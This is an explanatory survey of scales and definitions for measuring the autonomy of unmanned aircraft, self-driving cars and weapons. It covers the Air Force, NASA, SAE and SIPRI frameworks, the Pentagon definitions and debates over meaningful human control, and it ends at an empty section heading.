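Unmanned aircraft and driverless cars mostly do work that pilots and drivers used to do, so engineers can describe these machines by comparing them with the people they replace. The US Air Force listed the pilot's decisions that an aircraft could make for itself. A NASA engineer proposed asking observers whether they could tell a machine's flying from a pilot's. The car industry's standard records which parts of the driver's job the machine does. Two robotics researchers start from what a job requires of a skilled worker. These comparisons can rank the same machines differently, because only some depend on how well the machine does the work.

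### The Air Force's chart of pilot decisions

Around 2002, Bruce Clough and his team at the Air Force Research Laboratory set out to measure the autonomy of unmanned aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* (2014), they thought they should borrow metrics from researchers who study human performance, because they were designing algorithms "to replace pilot decision functions". In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2002), Clough described the human's role changing from pilot to operator to supervisor, and hoped that people would eventually be only the customers.

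The team chose the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making in combat that Air Force pilots already knew. A pilot who sees another aircraft observes it, orients by working out whose it is and where it is going, decides what to do, and acts. The team's chart of autonomous control levels, condensed in the table below, has a column for each step.

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
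|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10. Fully autonomous | Knows everything in the battlespace | Coordinates with others as necessary | Can be totally independent | Needs little guidance |
| 9. Swarm cognizance | Infers the intentions of allies and enemies in complex surroundings | Receives strategic goals for the group and infers enemy strategy | Chooses its own tactical goals and targets within a shared plan | The group achieves strategic goals unsupervised |
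| 8. Battlespace cognizance | Infers the intentions of those nearby, with less outside data | Receives strategic goals for the group and infers enemy tactics | Plans its own tasks and can choose targets of opportunity | The group achieves strategic goals with minimal supervision |
| 7. Battlespace knowledge | Tracks and predicts events over a limited area | Receives tactical goals for the group and estimates enemy paths | Plans its own tasks to meet the goals | The group achieves tactical goals with minimal supervision |
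| 6. Multi-vehicle cooperation | Senses at long range, with some outside data | Receives tactical goals for the group and senses or estimates enemy paths | Plans flight paths jointly with the group | As level 7, and may fly within about 100 yards of others |
| 5. Multi-vehicle coordination | Detects other aircraft with its own sensors | Receives a tactical plan and predicts its own failures | Replans its route for present and predicted conditions | Carries out the plan, hundreds of yards from others |
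| 4. Adapts to faults and events | Receives data from allies | Receives a plan and rules of engagement, and compensates for most failures | Replans its route when something happens | Carries out the plan, hundreds of yards from others |
| 3. Robust response to faults | Has a history and models of its own condition | Works out how serious a fault is and compensates for most | Compares its condition with what the mission needs | Carries out the plan |
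| 2. Changeable mission | Has sensors for its own condition | Detects faults, but gets new plans from outside | Switches between plans that people have supplied | Carries out the plan |
| 1. Preplanned mission | Has mission data and flight sensors | Tests itself before and after flight | Follows preset mission and abort plans | Needs miles of clear airspace |
| 0. Remotely piloted | Has flight sensors and a nose camera | Sends data to the pilot and receives commands | Nothing | The pilot controls it |

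Levels 2 to 4 mostly add the judgements a pilot makes when equipment fails or plans change. From level 5 upwards, most additions concern working in a group. An aircraft flying alone could survey an ocean for a month without help and still not clearly qualify for level 6, because it has no group to work with.

An aircraft can also be at different levels in different columns. On 27 December 2025, two prototypes of the Bayraktar Kızılelma, a Turkish unmanned fighter, flew in close formation and carried out a combat air patrol without human intervention in the control loop. Flying in formation away from threats is a level 6 example in the "Act" column. But the "Orient" column at that level also requires an aircraft to sense or estimate an enemy's path, and a formation flight is no evidence of that. The flight alone therefore supports a level 6 rating only in the "Act" column.

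Like Baker and Phillips's scale for spacecraft, the team's definition of full autonomy mixes capability with permission. A fully autonomous aircraft receives goals from people, turns them into tasks, does those tasks without human intervention, and "has authority to make all decisions".

The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) compared several military scales and found that the middle levels of one often seemed unrelated to those of another. The lowest levels also differ. The program for the X-45, an experimental combat drone, used a four-level scale whose lowest level was "manual operation", but at that level the aircraft still flew itself while a person directed the mission. At the lowest level of Clough's chart, the pilot also flies the aircraft.

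Like the NIST group, the committee thought a single number was too simple. It proposed separating *mission complexity*, the number of different activities a system can carry out with or without human help, from the *degree of autonomy* in each activity. A remotely piloted aircraft that can do many jobs would score high on complexity and low on autonomy.

### Crediting the vehicle with the operator's skill

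It matters whether a measure counts what a vehicle does by itself or what it does together with its operator. Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, illustrated this with three versions of an imaginary underwater vehicle, which had to travel from point A to D by way of B and C, through strong currents and obstacles. The first version did its own navigation, replanning and rescheduling. The second planned its own paths and avoided collisions, but relied on an operator to rearrange the mission if it fell behind schedule. An operator controlled the third entirely.

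Atyabi and colleagues scored the three vehicles on Clough's chart and two other measures. One, from the Draper Laboratory, gave all three the same score because it records which functions are available, not whether the vehicle or its operator provides them. If the communication link is good enough, a skilled operator can give a simple vehicle all the functions of an autonomous one. The other measure, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, scores how well a robot moves, manages energy and protects itself. It separated the three vehicles, but Atyabi and colleagues had assumed constant, reliable communication with the operator, which underwater vehicles rarely have. They concluded that none of the three measures truly showed the differences between the vehicles.

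The vehicles and scores were hypothetical, so this is an argument about how the measures work, not a field test. But the flaw in the Draper measure would matter in any comparison with people, because a machine that relies on a person's judgement would score as well as one that relies on its own.

Clough's chart mostly avoids this problem by specifying which decisions the aircraft makes, but it does not specify how good those decisions have to be. Suppose two aircraft replan their routes after an engine fault, and one usually chooses a safe route while the other chooses a dangerous one half the time. Both meet the "Decide" entry at level 4 because they replan when something happens. The chart would also fail to distinguish a new pilot from one with twenty years' experience, since they make the same kinds of decision.

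### NASA's levels of hands-on time

NASA engineers working on high-altitude aircraft that would fly for days or weeks found the Air Force's levels too numerous and too nuanced for scientific missions. *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy*, a 2005 paper by Young, Yetter and Guynn, described a simpler scale based mainly on *hands-on time*, the percentage of a pilot's time that the aircraft needs to fly the mission safely. Hands-on time leaves out people who operate the aircraft's cameras and other equipment.

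| Level | Name | Typical hands-on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote controlled | 100% |
| 1 | Simple automation | 80% |
| 2 | Remotely operated | 50% |
| 3 | Highly automated or semi-autonomous | 20% |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | Less than 5% |
| 5 | Collaborative operations | No more than 100% of one operator's time for the whole group |

Hands-on time is useful because researchers can measure it and it relates directly to cost. If an aircraft needs 20% of a pilot's time, one pilot might manage five of them, provided they don't all need attention at once. The levels are unevenly spaced, since going from level 0 to level 1 saves 20% of the pilot's time and going from level 1 to level 2 saves 30%.

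Levels 0 to 4 describe one aircraft, but level 5 describes several working together, each of which only has to reach level 3. An aircraft in a level 5 group could therefore need 20% of an operator's time, more than four times as much as an aircraft flying alone at level 4. The group might do more even though each member could be less independent.

### A Turing test for unmanned aircraft

The computer scientist Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if people exchanging typed messages with it could not tell it from a person. In *Feasibility of Turing-Style Tests for Autonomous Aerial Vehicle "Intelligence"*, Young (2007) applied this idea to flying by asking whether an unmanned aircraft could fly realistic missions so well that observers would think a pilot was controlling it.

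Young wanted an intuitive measure that would give consistent results across missions. He doubted that robot competitions could provide one, since a vehicle very well suited to one course might do badly elsewhere. He also thought that pass or fail was too crude for engineers and buyers, so he designed a graduated scale. For each aircraft, he recorded its level of autonomy on the NASA scale and an intelligence score from 0 to 10.

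He relied on human judges because he thought people recognise intelligence when they see it but can't easily define it. Heather Penney, an analyst quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, rejected a "you know it when you see it" definition of autonomy for military systems. The two positions are compatible, because observers might be able to judge the quality of flying without being able to see who made the decisions.

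Young described four protocols, or ways of running the test.

**Observation only.** Experienced pilots and drone operators watch a series of manoeuvres, either in a simulator or in real flight. Human pilots fly half of them and autonomous systems fly the other half, and the organisers hide which is which. The tasks could come from a US Army standard for helicopters, which includes hovering, landing on a slope and flying a slalom. For each task, the observers rate who or what seems to be in control:

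- 1 for a semi-autonomous system, with a person making some high-level decisions
- 2 for a fully autonomous system
- 3 for a junior or inexperienced pilot
- 4 for a senior or experienced pilot

The organisers average the ratings for the tasks that the autonomous system flew and ignore those for the human pilots. Young listed signs that might reveal that a machine is flying, such as slow or unsteady manoeuvres, sudden jerks, and poor reactions to obstacles or unexpected changes. In one version, the observers can also depart from the script and cause failures to see how the aircraft responds.

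**Active participation.** An aircraft that is hard to control may fly badly even if its software is good. In this protocol, the observers first fly the aircraft themselves by remote control and rate its handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which test pilots use to grade aircraft from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The formula then gives more weight to the tasks they found difficult.

For example, suppose the observers rate the aircraft's handling at 6 in a slalom and 2 in a hover. The slalom then counts three times as much. If the software gets a 4 for the slalom and a 2 for the hover, its weighted average is 3.5. If those scores are swapped, it is 2.5. The plain average is 3 in both cases.

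The observers also judge the same tasks on a standard model of an aircraft that researchers keep as a benchmark. This helps to separate difficulties specific to one aircraft from those any aircraft would have with the task.

In a **fly-off**, the autonomous system and human pilots fly the same missions, and the organisers compare how well they succeed, without anyone having to guess who is flying. The software passes if its overall success and handling match or exceed those of the pilots.

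### How the intelligence score depends on autonomy

For the first protocol, Young's formula for the intelligence score is

intelligence = (a/4) × (1 + level of autonomy) × mean rating

where *a* is a constant, which he sets at 1.666 in his example. An aircraft at level 5 that everybody mistakes for a senior pilot then scores 1.666/4 × 6 × 4, or about 10, the top of the scale. The table gives the results for several combinations.

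| Mean rating | Autonomy level 3 | Autonomy level 4 | Autonomy level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (seems fully autonomous) | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 (seems like a junior pilot) | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| 4 (seems like a senior pilot) | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

An aircraft with a mean rating of 3 scores 5.0 at level 3 and 7.5 at level 5, although the observers thought it flew equally well in both cases. A level 5 aircraft that everybody recognises as a machine gets 5.0, the same as a level 3 aircraft that seems to have a junior pilot.

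Young's reason is that an aircraft with more autonomy needs more intelligence to complete its missions. This makes some sense. If an operator spends 20% of the mission controlling a level 3 aircraft, the operator may deserve some of the credit for good flying, and a level 4 aircraft that does as well with less help deserves a higher score. The argument is weaker for level 5, because an aircraft in a level 5 group may need as much attention as one at level 3 but would still score 50% higher for the same flying.

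The formula also makes it harder to study how autonomy and intelligence are related. Across many aircraft, the two scores would tend to rise together partly because one is used to calculate the other. The mean rating alone would be a better measure for that purpose.

A manufacturer could exploit the formula by claiming a higher level of autonomy than its aircraft deserved. Young addressed this in the fly-off by having the organisers check how much time the operators spent on control. If the operators spent more than the claimed level allowed, the organisers would have to lower the level or discard at least some of the results.

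Renumbering the ratings can change the averages here, as it can with Sheridan and Verplank's levels. Young admitted that it was debatable whether "semi-autonomous" should get 1 and "fully autonomous" 2, or the other way round. Suppose aircraft A gets a 1 on half of its tasks and a 4 on the rest, while aircraft B gets a 2 on half and a 3 on the rest. At autonomy level 3, both score 4.2. Swapping the 1s and 2s gives A a score of 5.0 and B a score of 3.3.

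Observers' scores also depend on how closely an aircraft's flying resembles a human pilot's, which beyond a certain point is different from how well it flies. An aircraft that held its position more precisely than any human pilot might look obviously automatic, and an observer who correctly identified it as fully autonomous would give it a 2. A less steady aircraft that wobbled as if flown by a beginner might get a 3.

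The fly-off is better in this respect because a machine can do better than the pilots. Its formula is

intelligence = c × (1 + level of autonomy) × (1 − e^(−d × S))

where *S* is the machine's average mission success divided by the pilots' average, and *c* and *d* are constants. As with the formula of Beernaert and colleagues, the part in the last brackets approaches 1, so each further improvement adds less to the score. Comparing the two averages also helps engineers separate bad software from a bad aircraft. If both the software and the pilots do poorly, the aircraft itself may be unsuitable for the mission.

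But a higher autonomy level can still outweigh a lower success rate in the combined score. With *d* set at 1, a level 3 machine that matches the pilots scores 2.5 times *c*, while a level 5 machine that is only 60% as successful as the pilots scores 2.7 times *c*. A buyer who cares most about completing missions should look at the success rates first.

Young proposed these tests and formulas but reported no trial of any of them, so there is no evidence about whether observers would agree or whether scores would carry over to new missions. He expected the test alone to become less adequate as missions required more planning, because an aircraft's manoeuvres reveal little about how it chose its mission plan. He also thought people could devise similar tests for other machines. For cars, for example, driving instructors might watch recordings and guess whether a person was driving.

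Engineers can also compare the performance of machines and pilots without asking anyone to guess. In *Benchmarking of UAV Guidance Systems in Nap of the Earth (NOE) Flight*, Johnson and Bershadsky proposed metrics for guidance close to the ground that apply to aircraft with or without a pilot on board. They started with simple flights from one point to another and left missions such as searching and surveillance for later. Their metrics measure the flying more directly than Young's ratings but cover a much narrower part of a pilot's work.

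### Who does the driving

The best-known scale for cars is J3016, a standard that SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, first published in 2014 and revised in 2021. It defines the *dynamic driving task* as steering, controlling the speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing a destination. A car's level depends on who performs each part of the task, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the system works everywhere or only in certain conditions.

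| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if there is a problem | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | The system does one and the driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
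| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could manage |

A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, which can include the area, type of road, weather, time of day and speed. When Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a level 3 system, in Germany in 2022, the system's domain was congested motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. A level 3 system that is about to leave its domain signals the person to take over and must allow enough time to do so. A level 4 system must bring the car to a reasonably safe stop by itself if nobody takes over.

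The biggest change for the driver comes between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 system may steer, brake and change lanes for hours, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver can stop watching but must be ready to take over. At level 4, the passenger can go to sleep, provided the car stays within the conditions it was designed for.

These levels rank a vehicle's role in driving, not its skill. A shuttle that follows one quiet street at walking speed is at level 4 if it needs no driver and can deal with its own failures. A car that can steer itself across a continent, through cities and on motorways, is at level 2 if a driver has to watch it the whole way, even though it may well drive better than the shuttle. Two taxi services can both be at level 4 even if one has ten times as many crashes as the other.

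The manufacturer's intention determines a car's level, without any driving test. A prototype designed to drive without anyone's help counts as level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. The level therefore need not match either the car's autonomous capability or its observed autonomy. It describes how the designers have divided the work between the person and the car. To judge whether the car can do its share well enough, a regulator needs other evidence, such as its crash record.

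Palladyne AI's *From Remote Control to Collaborative Swarm Intelligence* praises the SAE levels because they depend on who is responsible for driving, not on how impressive a feature looks. The company sells software for robots and drones and recommends the same principle for drones, so it is not neutral, but it is right about cars. When responsibility is clearly divided, drivers know whether they may look away from the road. Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, was more critical of such scales in aviation and called the phrase "levels of autonomy" unsound. J3016 discourages the word "autonomous" for cars, partly because even the most advanced driving system follows its users' instructions rather than governing itself.

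Level 5 is the only level that uses a human driver as the standard for where a car can go. A level 5 car would have to work on any public road in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could handle. It could stop in a blizzard or on a flooded road if such a driver would have to. No manufacturer had put a level 5 car on sale by the end of 2025.

Driverless taxis are level 4 services. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Baidu's Apollo Go runs a similar service in several Chinese cities. Both companies have expanded by adding areas and conditions to the operational design domain while staying at level 4, so the SAE level does not reflect most of the progress since 2020.

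The level number also does not reflect some human help. J3016 distinguishes a remote driver, who controls the car from elsewhere, from a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a route while the system keeps driving. A service can use any number of remote assistants and remain at level 4. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark and some Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request to confirm this, and that the power cut had caused a surge in such requests.

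NASA's hands-on time would reveal this help if it included the assistants' time as well as time spent on direct control. A company that needed one assistant for every two cars would then score very differently from one that needed one for every hundred. But an evaluator also needs to know the operational design domain, because hands-on time doesn't reflect it. A car that needs almost no help because it never leaves one business park would score as well as a car that needs equally little help in a whole city.

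### Starting from the requirements of a job

Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, addressed the differences among machines that all work without an operator. An SAE level 4 rating, for example, leaves open which of two driverless cars does its job better. Gyagenda and Roth reasoned that robots ultimately replace skilled human workers, so they took the characteristics of human jobs and translated them into characteristics of robot tasks. From these they derived three metrics:

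- *requisite capability*, whether the robot has the abilities the task requires
- *reliability*, whether it can be depended on to perform them
- *responsiveness*, whether it responds quickly enough

Gyagenda and Roth then separated the *level* of autonomy from the *degree* of autonomy, based on the difference between having an ability and using it well. A car that can detect pedestrians has an ability that city driving requires, but it uses that ability badly if it often detects them too late to stop. On Clough's chart, an aircraft could get credit for merely having an ability, whereas in Gyagenda and Roth's framework, poor performance would also affect the result.

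Gyagenda and Roth use "degree" differently from the National Research Council's committee, which used "degree of autonomy" to mean how much of a particular activity the system did without people. Gyagenda and Roth consider only machines operating fully autonomously, so they use the term to describe how well the machine performs.

The first case study applies the framework to a car carrying out the dynamic driving task on a road. This is a convenient place to start because the job is familiar and the SAE definition already divides it into parts. Like a human driver, the car has to stay in its lane, control its speed, notice hazards and respond in time. The framework can then distinguish between cars at the same SAE level. For example, two level 4 cars might both have all the necessary abilities, but one might brake for a cyclist sooner and more consistently.

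The second case study analyses the rules of the Subterranean Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from 2018 to 2021. Teams sent robots into tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves to find objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and heated dummies representing survivors. A team scored a point for correctly identifying an object and reporting its position to within five metres. Only one person could supervise the robots during a run, and often lost contact with them because radio signals travel poorly underground.

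The rules help this kind of analysis because they turn a rescue worker's job into requirements that a robot can pass or fail. The robots had to move over rubble, map the surroundings, recognise objects and get their reports back to the surface. The five-metre limit set a standard of accuracy, and the time limit on each run made speed important. Because the case study concerns the rules, it can show what the job demands but not how autonomous any competitor's robots were.

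Starting from a job lets an evaluator apply the same standard to a person and a machine, and both can be judged on reliability and responsiveness. But it is hard to write down everything the job requires. A taxi driver's job description may mention safe driving and knowledge of the city but leave out noticing that a passenger has become ill, because an employer can assume that almost any adult would notice. A robot designed only to meet the written requirements might ignore the passenger and still get full marks.

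The human way of doing a job can also introduce requirements that a machine doesn't need. Drivers have to turn their heads to check their blind spots, but a car with cameras on every side does not. The evaluator should therefore require awareness of nearby vehicles and leave the method open. Participants in the NIST workshops disagreed about the same issue, and some thought that a mission's complexity depended on who carried it out. The issue is easier to settle for driving, where most people agree on what a good driver achieves, than for jobs in which experts disagree about what counts as good work.

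## Missiles and other weapons: three separate dimensions of autonomy

The scales for aircraft and cars mostly record how much of a pilot's or driver's job a machine does. With weapons, it matters more which parts of the job the machine does. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself but leaves every shot to its operator does most of a pilot's work. A buried mine does only one simple thing, but it is more worrying because nobody has to approve the explosion.

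### Scharre's alternative to levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that defining levels of autonomy was a waste of time and money. Paul Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, blamed the confusion over military scales on people using one word for three different things. Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army infantryman, proposed describing machines on three dimensions instead:

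- the command relationship between the person and the machine, meaning whether a person is in, on or out of the loop
- the complexity of the machine, from automatic devices that react mechanically, through automated ones that follow more elaborate rules, to autonomous ones that learn or behave in ways nobody could predict from their code
- the type of decision the machine makes, since some decisions are harder or riskier than others

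He compares a mine with a toaster. Once a person has set them, both work without further human involvement, and both use a simple mechanical switch. They therefore match on the first two dimensions, but they differ enormously in what happens when the switch closes.

The command relationship resembles the human-independence axis in NIST's ALFUS framework. But ALFUS scores the difficulty of the mission and its surroundings, whereas Scharre looks at the complexity of the machine itself. ALFUS also has no axis for the type of decision, so a robot that delivers ammunition and one that fires it could get the same profile.

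Scharre thinks it is meaningless to ask when machines will reach "full autonomy", because no machine will do every military task and people will still choose the mission. He prefers to ask whether a machine has enough autonomy for a particular job. In 2015, a drone that had lost contact with its operator could strike a fixed target programmed in advance, but attacking an unexpected target still required a person.

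### A mine, a missile, a ship's gun and a loitering munition

Four weapons show how much a weapon's autonomy can differ from one dimension to another. Most of the technical details come from *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

A landmine's only rule is to explode if the weight on it falls within a certain range. A typical homing missile gets its target from a person before launch, then follows the target's heat, radar reflection or other signal. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range, checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and whether its speed is within set limits. If all three are true, the gun can fire by itself while a person watches.

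The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a small unmanned aircraft that searches an area for an enemy radar and dives into it. Its operators choose the area and the type of target before launch, and the original model needs no further input from them.

| Weapon | Person's role once it is active | Complexity | What the weapon decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | None | A trigger | When to explode, and therefore whom or what it hits |
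| Homing missile (fire-and-forget) | None, but a person has already chosen the target | A seeker and a guidance system | How to reach the target |
| Phalanx | Watches and can stop it | Detects, tracks and ranks several threats | Which incoming objects to shoot, and when |
| Harpy (original model) | None, but people have already chosen the area and type of target | Navigates, searches and recognises targets | Which radar to attack, and when |

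These weapons rank differently on each of the three dimensions. The Phalanx comes last for freedom from human intervention, because it is the only one a person can stop. The mine comes last for complexity, and the Phalanx and the Harpy are near the top. If the decisions are ranked by how much they leave the choice of victim to the machine, the missile comes last and the mine arguably comes first, because it can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

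The missile's place also depends on which function is considered. A person chooses the target, so a human is in the loop for that decision, but nobody is in the loop for the steering. Scharre therefore says that calling a machine autonomous means little without specifying the task.

Scharre's dimensions are better for describing weapons than for measuring them. Types of decision have no natural order, and ranking "where to fly" below "whom to attack" requires a judgement about harm, on which people will differ. The boundaries between degrees of complexity are also unclear, as he admits. In 2015 he classed self-driving cars as automated because they followed rules, but a car that has learned much of its driving from data would be harder to classify.

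### What SIPRI found in 381 military systems

Boulanin and Verbruggen used Scharre's distinctions but concentrated on which functions each system could perform by itself. They gathered information on systems from China and eleven other large arms-producing countries, including the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea. Their sources included industry guides, company websites, press reports, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of the information.

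By April 2017 the dataset held 381 systems, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and 11 were unclear. More than half were aircraft. The most common autonomous function was movement, which 277 systems had. These systems often followed a series of map coordinates that a person had entered. At least 154 systems had autonomous functions for targeting, at least 56 for gathering or processing intelligence, and 42 for looking after themselves, for example by recharging or detecting faults.

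The 154 systems with targeting functions differed in what happened after the software found a target:

- In 50 systems, a person decided whether to attack.
- 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement. Most of these defended ships, vehicles or bases against incoming projectiles, usually under supervision.
- 24 only passed on information. All but one of these were definitely unarmed.
- For the other 31, public sources didn't make clear whether the system could fire by itself.

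Weapons that fired by themselves were not necessarily sophisticated. Most target-recognition software could identify only large, distinctive objects, such as tanks by their shape and height or submarines by their sound, and it did worse in bad weather or against cluttered backgrounds. Robotic sentry guns could detect a person but could not tell a civilian from a soldier. Automatic air defences date from the Second World War, and at least 89 countries had them. Four Israeli loitering munitions, including the Harpy, were the only offensive weapons in the dataset that could find and attack targets without help.

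These figures can't be used to estimate what share of the world's weapons are autonomous. SIPRI did not aim for a complete list, and it included only systems with at least one autonomous function. The figures are also nine years old.

The dataset also leaves out guided munitions, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. Boulanin and Verbruggen discuss them separately and conclude that the vast majority use autonomy only to find, follow and hit a target that people have already assigned. Missile engineers often call such weapons autonomous, meaning only that the missile finds the assigned target by itself.

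A few missiles are more autonomous. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone can be given an area to search instead of a particular target. It looks for armoured vehicles and reportedly uses high-resolution radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of no other operational guided munition that could select its own target. A Brimstone in this mode is closer to a Harpy than to an ordinary homing missile, so missiles can't all be given the same place on a scale of autonomy.

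### Roff's three indices

Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, covered many of the munitions that SIPRI left out. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, describes how Roff built a database of 284 weapons after the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for more information on weapons already in use. At UN meetings, delegates had usually mentioned only two or three existing weapons that seemed to be autonomous.

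Roff took the five largest arms exporters, which were Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany, and looked at deployed weapons from their main manufacturers. She recorded whether each weapon had each of about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing. She then grouped the capabilities into three indices:

- *self-mobility*, the ability to move by itself
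- *self-direction*, which concerns identifying targets
- *self-determination*, which covers setting goals, planning and communicating

Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination. This matches SIPRI's account of weapons that are good at finding what people tell them to find. Roff saw a trend towards better target identification, learning and communication, as militaries wanted to give their weapons more and vaguer tasks.

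Like Clough's chart, Roff's yes-or-no coding records whether a weapon has an ability, not how well that ability works. A weapon that mistakes one bus in ten for a tank gets the same mark as one that never does. The indices also describe the weapon rather than the people around it, so identical weapons in two armies would score the same even if only one army supervised them closely.

### Definitions without a scale

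Lawyers and officials often need a yes or no, because a rule either applies to a weapon or it doesn't. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines a weapon as *autonomous* if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that a supervisor can stop. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

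Under the directive, the Harpy and the Phalanx are both autonomous. An ordinary homing missile is semi-autonomous, even if it locks on to its target after launch, provided its users follow procedures that make it likely to find only the targets they chose. The directive doesn't cover mines. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks don't need the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. The approval a weapon needs therefore depends on its purpose as well as its autonomy.

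Roff objected that "select" is unclear. If a person detects a group of vehicles and the weapon picks one, the weapon has plainly selected a target. If the person names a type of vehicle and the weapon finds one an hour later, some would say that the person selected the target. The classification of a Brimstone searching an area depends on who is considered to have made the selection.

The definition may also change. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The following month, Tan (2026) called for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* and complained that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

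Military practice may change faster than the definitions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US armed forces revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new version describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which AI does so while a person monitors it. A Pentagon official responded that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions. The expected move would shift a weapon along Scharre's first dimension even if the type of decision it made stayed the same.

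Other governments define autonomous weapons very differently. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) examined twelve definitions from states and international organisations. The British one required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no existing weapon did. France described weapons without any human supervision and said none existed yet. China's list of basic characteristics included being impossible to stop once started. By contrast, the ICRC's definition, like the American one, covers weapons already in use.

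A government that sets the threshold this high can promise never to build autonomous weapons and still keep developing weapons like the Harpy. Taddeo and Blanchard therefore looked for a definition that didn't favour any side. They identified four relevant aspects: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose of use. They treat the first three as matters of degree. They consider autonomy and control separately because a weapon may be able to work without help while a person still supervises it and can call it off.

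Their own definition nevertheless has a sharp lower limit. An autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its internal state in pursuit of a goal without another agent's direct intervention. A mine doesn't qualify, because it only reacts to a trigger. The weapon must also be able to "identify, select or attack" a target by itself, which is a very broad requirement because of the "or". A homing missile that attacks the target its operator chose would seem to qualify, although the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous. The four aspects are useful for describing a weapon, but they don't resolve the disagreement about which weapons count as autonomous.

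### Tying human control to the mission

Daniele Amoroso, a scholar of international law, and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini started from how much control people ought to keep. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), they gave three reasons for keeping a person involved. The person can prevent or limit the damage when the weapon goes wrong, can be held responsible for the attack, and ensures that a moral agent makes the decision to use force. They adapted five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

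| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack. |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack. |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, but a person supervises and can override it. |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation. |

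This scale is close to Sheridan and Verplank's table, but Amoroso and Tamburrini use it to set requirements, not to describe what a machine does. Each of their rules has the form "if the weapon has this mission, in this place, and does its task in this way, then people must exercise at least this much control". The default is strict control, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. One possible exception is defending a ship or an inhabited base against incoming missiles, where level 4 supervision might be enough because there is no time to approve each shot.

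The same weapon could therefore need different amounts of control in different places. A gun like the Phalanx might operate at level 4 on the open sea but need closer control in a busy harbour, where a stray burst could hit a ferry. A weapon whose software kept learning during the mission might need closer control than one with fixed rules, because its behaviour would be harder for operators to predict.

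One practical objection is that states unable to agree on what an autonomous weapon is will struggle to agree on a list of exceptions, and each will want an exception for the weapons it already owns. Missions also change. If a defensive gun starts firing at small boats, somebody has to notice that a different rule now applies.

A more serious objection is that formal human control may achieve little. A supervisor with three seconds to veto a shot may have no real chance to judge it. People with full control also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who had plenty of control by Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the ship's combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the crew believed it was a fighter descending to attack.

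The *Vincennes* case suggests that the rules should specify the quality of human control as well as the amount. It doesn't show that less control would be better, because people would still have to answer for the machine's errors. Roff, who considers talk of a human "in the loop" unhelpful, worked with Richard Moyes on conditions for the quality of control, including predictable technology, accurate information for the user, and enough time to intervene.

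Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a state was following such rules. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, can attack with or without a person in the loop. An enemy or an inspector watching one dive at a radar can't tell which mode it is in.

### Estimating autonomy from behaviour

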